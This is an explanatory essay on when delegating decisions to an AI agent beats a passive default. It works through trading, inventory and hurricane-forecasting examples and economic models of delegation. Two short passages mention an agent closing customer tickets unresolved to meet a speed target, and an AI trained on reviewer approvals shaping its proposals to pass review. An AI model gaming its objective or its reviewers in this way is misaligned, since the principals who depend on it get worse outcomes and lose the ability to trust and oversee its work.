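# When delegating decisions to an AI agent beats a passive default, and how principals can tell

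## The choice between an AI agent and a passive default

A person with savings can put them in an index fund, a low-cost fund that holds the stocks in a market index and requires no further decisions, or let an AI agent trade the account. An AI agent is an AI system that makes decisions and carries them out without approval of each one. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the American brokerage Robinhood was the first to offer a very large public, about 29 million customers, a trading agent that requires no technical skill. Customers could choose among OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and give instructions in plain English, from a single purchase of Ford stock to a strategy that runs overnight. Robinhood (2026) was less specific about the date, describing the agents as "coming soon" to eligible US customers.

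A Robinhood executive said that investors who do not use the company's products are at a disadvantage. Bloomberg's *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) disagreed, noting that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. There was little performance record to support either view, since the article appeared within two weeks of the announcement.

The saver is the principal, the person or institution that the agent decides for and that bears the result. The index fund is the passive default, which is what would happen without the agent. A default is usually a cheap, fixed course of action. A shop's default might be a simple rule for reordering stock, and an office's might be its existing procedure. Often several defaults are possible, and whether the agent does better can depend on which one the principal picks for the comparison.

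The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics, where Jensen and Meckling defined an agency relationship in 1976 as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. They showed that this arrangement causes losses whenever the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on assurances, and some value is still lost through decisions the principal would not have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the theory to software. According to the paper, an AI agent has no interests of its own (a contested premise), but the losses remain because no one can specify an objective completely. For example, an agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved.

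### Delegation and advice

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. A saver who connects an outside agent to Robinhood gives it authority to trade, but must monitor it and bear every loss from its trades, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. This is still delegation in the sense that matters to a principal, because the agent may act within some range without asking.

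With advice, the AI system proposes and a person decides. On Robinhood a single setting separates the two. Approval of each trade is on by default, which makes the AI an adviser, and the customer can switch it off at any time, which makes it an agent. (A customer who approves everything unread has delegated in all but name.)

Evidence about AI advice does not necessarily apply to delegation. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors whose wealth management platform gave them an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Adopting it raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points and reduced the return investors lost to poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points. This benefit came largely from moving people toward the passive default, and it does not show whether the same models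 would trade well on their own.

An AI can also do better as an adviser than as an agent on the same task. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants play a stock-ordering game built on real demand data. A standard ordering rule alone scored 0.376 on a normalized measure of profit. A language model that saw the rule's recommendation and then decided alone scored 0.482, or 0.464 when a person gave it strategic guidance every few periods. People who read the model's recommendation and made the final decision themselves scored 0.534, though the scores leave out the cost of the person's time. People may want to make the final decision anyway. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI in negotiations, found that users who preferred an adviser valued keeping control, even though full delegation brought economic gains.

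### The net-advantage test

A principal should delegate when

A − F − O − L > 0,

with all four terms in the same money and over the same period. A is the gross advantage: how much better the agent's ordinary decisions turn out than the default's, before any costs. F is the agent's price. O is the oversight cost, the time and money that go into instructing, monitoring, checking and correcting the agent. L is the expected loss from rare serious errors, meaning the chance of each error times its cost. What remains is the net advantage.

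For the saver, F includes the charge for running the model and any data subscriptions. Robinhood waives the model charge for GPT-6 Luna until the end of 2026, and data subscriptions cost $5 to $30 a month. On a $20,000 account, a $30 subscription is 1.8% a year. The agent would have to beat the index fund by that much just to cover the subscription, not counting the time the saver spends watching it.

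L is the easiest term to forget because in most years no such loss occurs. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee had set up with $50,000 and an instruction to make no mistakes. Within three days of going live in February 2026, the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but instead sent its entire holdings, by its own account about $250,000. This case shows how large a single error can be next to the ordinary gains, though one case can't establish an error rate. If an agent has a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing a whole $20,000 account, L is $200, which cancels an ordinary advantage of one percentage point. Robinhood confines its agents to a dedicated account, so savers can limit L by limiting how much they deposit there.

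A worked example makes the bookkeeping plainer. A firm lets an agent reorder its stock in place of a fixed rule, such as "order 50 more when fewer than 20 are left." The agent makes 1,000 decisions a year, each worth $12 more than the rule's, so A is $12,000. The agent costs $2,000. An employee checks every decision at $6 each, which makes O $6,000. Without checks the agent's serious errors, an order with an extra zero for instance, would come to four a year at $2,000 each. Checking catches half of them, so L is $4,000. Then

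A − F − O − L = 12,000 − 2,000 − 6,000 − 4,000 = 0.

The firm would be exactly as well off with its old rule, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise $12,000 of better decisions. If the agent's improvement were worth $13 a decision, the firm would gain $1,000 a year, and at $11 it would lose $1,000. The firm also spends $6,000 on checks that prevent $4,000 of losses, which is a good reason to look for cheaper checks.

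The $12 average covers ordinary decisions and excludes serious errors. If the firm had included them, the two errors that escape each year would have lowered the average to $8. Subtracting L would then have counted them twice, giving a false net advantage of minus $4,000. The opposite mistake is probably more common. A principal looks at a year in which no serious error happened to occur and treats the average as the net advantage, without subtracting L.

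In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a similar test to judge whether AI saves time, solving for the time per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. For the stock-ordering firm, the equivalent figure is $2,000 per error, because the $4,000 left after price and oversight is divided between two uncaught errors. A manager who cannot say what a serious error costs may still be confident that the cost is well above or below $2,000. Lijo also counts only the defects beyond those in unaided work. Similarly, if the old rule sometimes fails badly too, L should be the agent's expected loss minus the rule's.

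Giving the agent more freedom lowers O, because the principal has less to review, but raises L, since more actions can go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-stakes tasks, rigorous monitoring can cost so much that delegating to a human is cheaper.

The answer also holds only for a particular kind of decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that to trust an agent with whatever decision arises, a principal must defer completely to the agent's expectations, even when the two share aims. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense under much weaker conditions. A firm that finds its agent worth using for stock orders has learned little about whether to let it set prices.

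### Whether the advantage exists and whether anyone can tell

The test is whether the net advantage is positive, which can be true even when the principal cannot know it.

A second firm's agent has a gross advantage of $6,000 a year, a price of $2,000 and an oversight cost of $1,000. The only serious error it can make would cost $40,000 and has a true chance of 1 in 20 each year. L is then $2,000, the net advantage is $1,000, and the firm is right to use the agent. But the firm does not know this chance. If it were 1 in 10, L would be $4,000 and the agent would lose the firm $1,000 a year. A first year without the error is weak evidence that the chance is 1 in 20, because the safer agent has a 95% chance of a clean year and the riskier one has a 90% chance. Even five clean years in a row have a 77% chance with the safer agent and a 59% chance with the riskier one. A manager who initially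 thought the two rates equally likely would expect a net advantage of zero at the start and about $134 a year after five clean years.

So the agent is worth hiring, even though the firm could not collect enough evidence to prove it in a reasonable time. The firm can still act on its best estimate, but it cannot treat the clean years as proof or the lack of proof as a sign that the agent is worthless.

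Observing more decisions makes it easier to judge an agent, but confirming that its errors are rare takes many decisions. Lijo calculates that certifying an error rate of 0.85% or less with 95% confidence takes 352 checked drafts with no errors. Someone has to pay for those checks before knowing whether the agent beats the default.

Plentiful evidence can still be unreliable because of how it was produced. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reported that the bank's AI agents beat a conventional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds in every historical test. The researchers could not rule out that the language models had been trained on text describing how the markets in the tests turned out, so the perfect record could reflect a large advantage or none.

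### The statistics of skill and luck

Ordinary results vary from one decision to the next, so an average over a limited number of them will differ from the true average. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For independent results, it is the standard deviation (the typical spread of single results around their average) divided by the square root of the number of results. Suppose the stock-ordering agent's advantage averages $12 per decision with a standard deviation of $150, because some orders turn out far better than the rule's and others far worse. After 100 decisions, the standard error is 150 ÷ √100 = $15, which is larger than the advantage. After 1,000, it is about $4.74. Decisions that share a cause, such as one warm summer, provide less information than independent ones, so this formula understates their standard error.

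The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, which gives 0.8 after 100 decisions and about 2.5 after 1,000. If the true advantage were zero, luck would produce a value above 2 or below -2 about one time in twenty, and researchers conventionally call results beyond those values statistically significant. A high t-statistic for A does not reduce F, O or L. In the example, the agent's gross advantage is significant after a year, but its net advantage is still zero.

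Published results often come with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. In a larger test without human players, Baek and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash and the standard ordering rule on 1,320 inventory problems. The model scored 0.494 and the rule 0.445, each with a 95% interval of ±0.018, so each standard error is about 0.009. If the two scores varied independently, the gap of 0.049 would have a standard error of about 0.013 and a t-statistic near 3.8. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, though comparing the methods problem by problem would be more exact because both faced the same problems.

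Investment returns need a further step, because a saver can earn more simply by taking more risk. Exposure is the part of a result that comes from a risk anyone could take cheaply, such as holding the stock market. Alpha is what remains after subtracting the exposures, and it is the usual measure of skill. In the simplest version,

return − cash rate = alpha + beta × (market return − cash rate) + noise,

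where the cash rate is what safe deposits pay and beta measures how strongly the account moves with the market. Say cash pays 4%, the market returns 10% and the agent returns 13%. The agent seems to be three points ahead of the index fund. But if it holds stocks that swing one and a half times as much as the market, beta is 1.5, and exposure alone accounts for 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 13%. Leaving noise aside, alpha is zero. A return of 14% would have meant an alpha of one point.

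The market is only one such exposure. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models as they were made, so the outcomes could not have been in the models' training data. The models favored large companies, recent winners and stocks with high prices relative to book value, and selected stocks mainly by how much media attention the company received. After adjusting for these kinds of exposures, the study found no statistically significant alpha, which means the true alpha could be zero or too small to distinguish from noise.

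The Sharpe ratio combines return and risk by dividing the average return above the cash rate by the standard deviation of returns. If the figures above were long-run averages and the market's returns had a standard deviation of 16%, the index fund's ratio would be 6 ÷ 16 = 0.375. The agent with a beta of 1.5 and no alpha would have the same ratio, 9 ÷ 24 = 0.375 (again ignoring noise). An agent therefore can't raise its ratio just by taking more everyday risk. The ratio is much less useful for detecting the risk of rare disasters, because a loss that has not happened yet adds nothing to the standard deviation. An agent like Lobstar Wilde could have had an excellent Sharpe ratio before it gave everything away.

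## Which default the agent should be compared with

Suppose a saver has $20,000 in a brokerage account that pays 4% on cash. Over a year, an AI agent trading the account earns 7% while an index fund earns 10%. The agent has made $600 less than the fund would have, but its vendor could truthfully advertise that it made $600 more than cash would have.

One kind of default is doing nothing, such as leaving money in cash. A second is a simple rule, such as buying an index fund. A third is the existing human procedure, such as having a clerk approve invoices. A fourth is a public price or consensus. For example, someone who needs a candidate's chance of winning an election can copy the betting odds, which combine the judgments of many people who lose money when they are wrong.

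A human procedure usually costs much more to run than the other three defaults, and replacing it saves that money. Leaving serious errors aside, if a clerk handles an invoice for $9 and an agent does it for $2, including oversight, the agent's decisions can be up to $7 worse per invoice before the firm loses money. With this default, F and O in the net-advantage test should be the agent's costs minus the clerk's.

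A principal should usually compare the agent with the best default they would actually adopt. A saver who can buy an index fund in five minutes should compare the agent with the fund. Cash is the right comparison only for a saver who would never get around to buying the fund.

### The skill score

Weather forecasters measure performance against a default with the skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ default's error)

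On a skill score, a perfect forecaster scores 1, one no better than the default scores 0, and one worse than the default scores below 0. The default is generally an unskilled forecast. *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian research center CAWCR, lists random chance, climatology (the long-run average) and persistence (the assumption that nothing will change) as examples.

The US National Hurricane Center combines the last two. CLIPER5, its no-skill baseline for a storm's track, predicts from the behavior of past storms and inputs such as the storm's current motion, without using information about the current state of the atmosphere. A similar formula for wind speed accounts for weakening over land. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) scored the Center's official 2025 forecasts, which human specialists write, against these baselines.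 They also scored Google DeepMind's AI model and HCCA, a consensus that weights several models by their past performance.

| Average error in 2025 | No-skill baseline | HCCA consensus | Official forecast | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 2 days ahead (nautical miles) | 191.0 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 41.4 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead (nautical miles) | 428.8 | 162.4 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
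| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead (nautical miles) | 403.7 | 121.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 12 hours ahead (knots) | 8.4 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

For Atlantic tracks two days ahead, the skill of DeepMind's model is 1 − 41.4 ÷ 191.0 = 0.78 against the baseline and 1 − 41.4 ÷ 49.2 = 0.16 against the official forecast. For wind speed 12 hours ahead, its skill is 0.15 against the baseline and −0.16 against the official forecast, so it does better than the baseline default but worse than the official one.

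The score also corrects for how hard a season was to forecast. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official three-day forecasts of wind speed had errors 45% larger than their average over the previous five years. But the storms were unusually difficult to predict, and the baseline's errors were 65% larger than their own average, so the official skill score rose from 0.43 to 0.50.

Critics have argued that CLIPER5 measures difficulty poorly and that the Center should judge its forecasters against a consensus of models instead. The Center's own unpublished study found that CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in the errors of official one-day track forecasts from 1990 to 2009, but only 23% for five-day forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the baseline suitable for a whole season but less useful for a single storm.

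Some expert forecasts barely improve on their default. The forecasting group TSR predicted 14 named storms and seven hurricanes for the 2026 Atlantic season, almost the same as the long-run averages of 14.4 and 7.2. According to ProgramBusiness' *Extended Range Forecast Signals Near-Normal North Atlantic Hurricane Activity in 2026*, TSR's forecasts this far ahead have had skill of 0 to 2%. The season produced 10 named storms and one hurricane, according to *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) from NOAA, the US weather agency.

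A skill score is a ratio, but the net-advantage test requires the benefit to be expressed in money. Cutting the average error from two miles to one gives a skill score of 0.5, but that improvement may be worth nothing.

### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

DeepMind's model advises the Center's specialists, who decide what to publish, so it is not an agent. Still, its record is the kind of evidence the Center would need before publishing the model's forecasts unedited.

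In the Atlantic in 2025, the model's track errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, but about 3% larger at five days. In the eastern Pacific, its track errors were very slightly larger for the first day and 22% smaller at five days. Its wind speed errors there were 8 to 27% larger than the official forecast's across all lead times.

DeepMind's model continued to lead on track forecasts in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through September 6 its track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equal on wind speed, and HCCA did best. When Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, the traditional physics-based models had put its landfall too far west and at least a day late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted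 the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026).

Storm forecasts are easier to judge than most decisions. The Center issued 538 forecasts for the two oceans in 2025, one every six hours for each storm, and within days everyone could see where each storm had gone. Outsiders can score the forecasts, as James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, did for the 2026 comparison. The storm takes the same path whichever forecast the Center publishes, so every forecaster and every default can be scored on every storm, whereas a firm whose agent sets prices never sees what its old prices would have earned.

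Even here, the number of forecasts overstates the strength of the evidence, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm are far from independent. The 135 two-day forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic comparison came from only about a dozen storms, and the 59 five-day forecasts came from fewer. The same result in a second season is better evidence, although the 2026 figures are preliminary and include little data from the Atlantic, where the season was quiet.

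The official forecast also doesn't quite show what would happen without AI. The Center began using AI models in late June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus forecasts, as its operations chief Dan Brown said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). If seeing the model's output helped the specialists, the comparison understates the model's contribution.

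Average error doesn't measure how steady a forecast is, though. The specialists change a forecast gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy, because officials who are planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors, but its early predictions jumped around much more than the official ones. Its lower average track error therefore doesn't settle whether officials would be better off with its unedited forecasts.

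The result also does not carry over to other AI models. Lowry notes that in 2025 the European weather center's AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's but predicted wind speed less accurately than simple climatology.

### Equal weighting

Equal weighting, or the 1/N rule, is an even simpler default for investors than an index fund. It splits money evenly among N assets, restores the even split at regular intervals, and requires no forecasts.

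The standard alternative is mean-variance optimization, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 to find the mix of assets with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. An investor must first estimate each asset's expected return and volatility and how closely the assets move together. Small mistakes in those estimates can do great damage, as an example in DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's 2006 draft, *1/N*, demonstrates. Two assets both have an expected return of 8%, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99, so the right answer is half in each. But the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. With equal volatilities, each weight is proportional to that asset's expected return minus 0.99 times the other's:

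9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Dividing by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. For every dollar of savings, the investor would sell $5.35 of the second asset without owning it and put $6.35 into the first. The true expected return is still 8%, but the standard deviation rises from 20% to about 26%.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 optimizing models on seven sets of market data. None was consistently better than equal weighting on the Sharpe ratio, on return after a penalty for risk, or on the amount of trading. Errors in the estimates reduced performance by more than optimizing improved it. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months of data, but with 25 assets they would need more than 3,000 months before they could expect the basic method to beat equal weighting, and with 50 assets more than 6,000.

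DeMiguel and colleagues proposed equal weighting as a benchmark and said they were not recommending it as a strategy. The popular claim that it will win for another five hundred years comes from their figure of 6,000 months for 50 assets, which applies to the most basic optimizer under assumptions fitted to US stocks. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, finds the academic evidence more mixed than the popular claim suggests.

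Other researchers responded with optimizers designed to beat equal weighting. Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive diversification*, tested 13 of them. All 13 beat equal weighting on a widely used dataset of 25 stock portfolios. Li then drew 6,000 datasets at random from US stocks. No optimizer was significantly better than equal weighting in more than 10% of these datasets, and most of the optimizers were significantly worse overall.

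Optimizers can sometimes beat equal weighting, though. They did relatively well when expected returns were high and varied widely between assets, and when volatility was low. Li used signals like these to switch between each optimizer and equal weighting, and the combination beat equal weighting alone. In Chinese stocks, optimizers that cannot bet against a stock have kept an advantage even after trading costs.

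### Four conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison is fair only if the principal could have used the default at the cost the comparison assumes. At the Hurricane Center, the forecast cycle that starts at noon ends with a published forecast at 3 p.m., but the noon run of the main American weather model isn't ready until about 4 p.m. Comparing a forecaster with that run would be unfair because nobody could have used it in time. The Center instead uses an earlier run, adjusted to the storm's current position. Similarly, a stock index has no fees, but a saver can only invest in it through a fund that charges them.

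The principal also has to choose the default before seeing the results. If an agent and four defaults are equally good and their ranking depends only on luck, the agent has a one-in-five chance of finishing last. A vendor who picks the comparison afterward then has an 80% chance of finding a default that the agent beat. Choosing the test data afterward can mislead in the same way, which is how Li explains the apparent success of the 13 optimizers.

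The third condition is that the default carries similar risk to the agent's choices. The agent that earned 7% when cash paid 4% and the index fund returned 10% did no better than a saver who split the money equally between cash and the fund. Its $600 lead over cash could have come entirely from taking more market risk. A default can also look better than the agent because the default is riskier. Li cites research suggesting that equal weighting's good returns are compensation for a higher risk of extreme losses, in which case an optimizer with slightly lower returns might still be the better choice.

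The agent and the default should be compared using the same information and the same cases. After each season, the Center works out a more accurate record of where every storm was. Running CLIPER5 on that record makes its errors substantially smaller, but forecasters at the time had only live estimates, so the Center runs CLIPER5 on those. It also scores all the models in a comparison on the same set of forecasts. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so the Center dropped those storms for every model.

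### Why people keep a default

People often stay with a default simply because it is there. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired shortly before the change. Many of the new participants kept the 3% contribution and the low-risk money market fund the company had picked for them. Changing a default takes effort, people put it off, and some take the employer's choice as advice. A default's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it suits the people who keep it.

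*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models when a default serves people well. In the model, each employee has an ideal savings rate, loses more the further the default is from that rate, and must spend time and effort to switch. Employees also procrastinate, so they can stay with a bad default longer than they would want to.

Suppose an employee loses $10 a year times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between the default rate and their ideal rate, and changing the rate costs $50 of effort. If three employees' ideal rates are 5%, 6% and 7%, a default of 6% costs them $10, nothing and $10, so all three should keep it. If their ideal rates are 0%, 6% and 12%, the same default costs the first and third $360 each, so those two should switch to their ideal rates.

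When needs differ this much and people tend to procrastinate, the best policy under the model is to have no default and require everyone to choose. At a company that required a choice, enrollment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. Poor financial knowledge is a reason to keep a default, because people who have to choose may choose badly.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that tailors its decisions. Suppose an agent could set each employee's ideal rate for $50 per person. Everyone in the first group would waste the money. In the second group, two employees would be $310 better off and the third $50 worse off. The average gain would be $190, even though the third employee should have kept the default.

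### Defaults that go out of date

Calling a default passive can obscure that somebody chose it, perhaps long ago and for different circumstances. The company in Madrian and Shea's study chose a money market fund as its default, which is safe but tends to earn little over a working life. Since 2007, US rules have steered employers toward default funds that include stocks. Even an index fund follows rules that the index provider's staff write and revise.

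This is a good reason not to presume that the default is right, and to count its errors as carefully as the agent's. An old default can still be useful. The Atlantic version of CLIPER5 uses storm data that end in 2004, and its age helps the Center compare seasons because the standard stays the same. But to decide whether to delegate, the principal needs to compare the agent with the best low-effort option available now.

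The default can improve by incorporating the AI system it competes with. Before each season, the Center reviews which models to include in its consensus forecasts, and it has added DeepMind's model to some of them this way. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the company was also making the model open source. As the default improves, an AI system can lose its advantage without getting any worse, so a principal who is paying for that advantage should repeat the comparison. As of mid-October 2026, the track forecasts from DeepMind's model were still better than the official ones.

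## When an agent's knowledge outweighs its different aims

An AI agent can adapt its decisions to current circumstances, which a fixed default cannot do, but its aims may differ slightly from the principal's. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for managers and their employees. Their models give a condition under which the agent's better knowledge outweighs the difference in aims.

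### The delegation condition

Suppose a shop orders milk every morning. The best order averages 50 crates but varies with the weather and local events. Its standard deviation is 3 crates, so its variance (the standard deviation squared) is 9. A wrong order costs the shop $1 times the square of the number of crates it misses by, so a miss of two crates costs $4 and a miss of four costs $16. The default is to order 50 crates every day, which costs the shop the variance on average, or V = $9 a day.

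An AI agent looks at the forecast and recent sales before ordering. Its estimates are right on average, but a random error e remains, with variance s = 2. The agent also orders b crates more than its estimate, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid empty shelves. Its total miss is b + e, and the expected cost is

E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b × E[e] + E[e²] = b² + s,

since the average error, E[e], is zero. If oversight costs O, the shop should delegate when

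b² + s + O < V.

This is the net-advantage test with the agent's price and rare serious errors left out. The gross advantage is V − b² − s.

With b = 2, the agent costs 4 + 2 = $6 a day, so the shop can spend up to $3 a day on oversight before the default becomes cheaper. With b = 3, the agent costs 9 + 2 = $11, so the shop should keep the default even if oversight is free. Without oversight costs, the agent breaks even at a bias of about 2.6 crates. This threshold depends on how wrong the default tends to be. If the best order had a variance of only 5, the agent with b = 2 would cost more than the default, despite its better information.

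A manager who knew that the agent always ordered two crates too many could subtract two, as long as the agent didn't react. A human employee who wanted large orders would notice the correction and ask for more, and much of the economic theory is about this kind of reaction.

### Limits, advice and real authority

In 1977, the economist Bengt Holmström asked how much discretion a principal should give an agent who is better informed but possibly biased. He showed that, under simple assumptions, the principal should let the agent choose freely within a range. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) extends the question to agents with outside options.

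For the shop, this means a cap on orders. Assume the agent's estimates are spread evenly between 45.4 and 54.6 crates, which gives them a variance of 7 and leaves the 2 that the agent cannot predict. With b = 2, the best cap is 52.6 crates, and it lowers the agent's cost from $6 to about $4.84 a day. With b = 3, the best cap is 51.6 and the cost falls from $11 to about $7.07. The agent that the condition ruled out is now worth using if oversight costs less than $1.93. The cap stops the agent from ordering too much on busy days, at the price of some orders that are too small. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, considers a principal who does not know whether the agent shares their tastes. A limit then restrains an untrustworthy agent but also gets in the way of a trustworthy one. (A principal can also guarantee a default and vary the discretion added to it, as in *Delegation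 without Priors* (2026).)

The shop could instead ask the agent for advice and let the manager decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating is better than asking for advice if the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An adviser who wants larger orders has a reason to exaggerate, and a manager who knows this discounts the advice.

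In the shop, this would destroy most of the adviser's information. In the standard model of such advice, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an adviser with b = 2 can credibly send only two messages: that the best order is very low, in which case the manager orders 45.7 crates, or that it is not, in which case the manager orders 50.3. The first message is credible only for the lowest 6% of estimates, so on most days the manager learns almost nothing. Relying on advice costs the shop $7.75 a day, compared with $6 for full delegation and $9 for the default.

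*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that the ranking reverses when a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The ranking may also fail to hold for an AI system that reports its estimate honestly and does not anticipate the manager's correction. In a stock-ordering game run by Baek and colleagues, people who read a language model's recommendation and then decided for themselves did better than the model deciding alone.

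*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever actually decides. A principal who lacks the time to study a proposal will usually approve it, for fear of choosing something worse. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal could have refused. The saver who approves every trade unread has only formal authority.

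In their model, the principal and the agent each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Say the best project is worth $100 to the principal and the agent's favorite is worth $80. The principal has a 50% chance of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has a 40% chance. A principal who keeps formal authority picks the best project when informed and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal, if there is one:

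0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 80 = $66.

If the agent has formal authority, it picks its favorite when informed and otherwise follows the principal's suggestion:

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = $62.

The $4 difference comes from cases in which the principal and the agent are both informed and the agent gets its way. Giving up formal authority therefore benefits the principal only if something else improves. Aghion and Tirole mainly suggest that initiative would improve, because people investigate more when nobody can overrule them. If the agent's chance of being informed rose to 70%, delegation would be worth $71.

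An AI agent's effort depends on its settings and computing budget, and probably not on who has the final say, so the case for giving up formal authority to encourage effort is much weaker for AI. The main remaining reason to give it up is that the principal's time is expensive. A principal can save time and keep some control by letting the agent act without approval and reversing bad decisions afterward, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. If a reversal costs $30, only mistakes that cost more than $30 are worth reversing.

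Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. An agent that knows it can be vetoed has a reason to propose whatever will pass. This applies to an AI agent only if it adapts its proposals to its reviewer, as one trained on reviewers' approvals might.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann and colleagues describe an AI agent by its accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the facts), its alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's), and its reach (the set of options open to it). In the shop, s measures accuracy and b measures alignment. Reach doesn't matter there because the possible orders are the same for the agent and the default.

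The analysis starts with an agent that shares the principal's aims. It uses a theorem from Dorst and others (2021) that a principal should be willing to hand such an agent every possible decision if, and only if, the principal totally trusts it. Total trust means that when the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal also expects it to be at least t, for any quantity and any t.

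Their example has two possible states, a and b, which the principal considers equally likely. The agent is 80% confident in a when a is true and 90% confident in b when b is true. The principal must bet $1 on one of the states at even odds. Without help, the bet has an expected value of zero. The agent would bet correctly in both states, so delegating is worth $1. The principal can totally trust this agent because its beliefs are closer to the truth than the principal's in either state.

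A very accurate agent can still fail the test. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident. On bets that win or lose $1, it makes 80 cents on average. It would also accept a bet that wins $1 or loses $20, because it expects to gain 79 cents, but it would lose $1.10 on average. A principal could sensibly let this agent take the first kind of bet and forbid the second.

Different aims make universal delegation harder still. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who would delegate every decision must rank any two options as the agent does, once the principal has learned what the agent believes and wants. If they ranked a pair differently, the agent could face a choice between just those two options and would pick the one the principal considers worse. The proof assumes that the range of possible decisions is broad enough to include such two-option choices.

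Much less agreement is enough for one kind of decision. In another of their examples, a principal who gives rain a 50% chance will face a bet that wins 1 − x dollars if it rains and loses x dollars if it doesn't. The agent gives rain either a 60% or a 40% chance. The principal thinks the agent is so underconfident that 60% means rain is certain and 40% means it won't rain. Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, whatever x is, and is better when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. But at x = 0.9, the agent turns down the bet even when it gives rain a 60% chance, while the principal would accept if they knew that estimate.

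Reach can make an agent valuable even if it knows nothing extra. Herrmann and colleagues imagine Alice, who will face one of three boxes of uncertain value, and Bob, who will face one of those three or one of two better ones. They have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box only if its average value isn't negative. Alice's average payoff is about 0.67 and Bob's is 1.90, so Alice should be willing to pay Bob up to 1.23 to take her place. Reach can also hurt, as when the trading bot Lobstar Wilde was able to send its entire holdings to a stranger, which an index fund would never do.

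Delegating is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the agent's fee. In one example, Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate to Bob, although his fee is larger than her expected gain in money. Alice can leave a box closed or open it and receive −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Bob can learn one amount that isn't in the box before deciding for her, but he values money differently from Alice and charges $50. His decisions are worth only about $23 to her on average, so delegating leaves her about $27 worse off than keeping the box closed.

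### When a better AI lowers total value

An AI agent often works alongside people and can change what they do. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm with an employee and an AI. The AI has a fixed chance of finding the firm's best project. The employee can also look for projects, but looking takes effort, which is wasted whenever the AI succeeds and has the final say. A better AI therefore gives the employee less reason to look, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling "asleep at the wheel."

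With one simple formula for the cost of effort, the employee's chance of finding a project equals the AI's chance of failing. The results below also assume that the employee's favorite project is the firm's favorite and that its value is 1.

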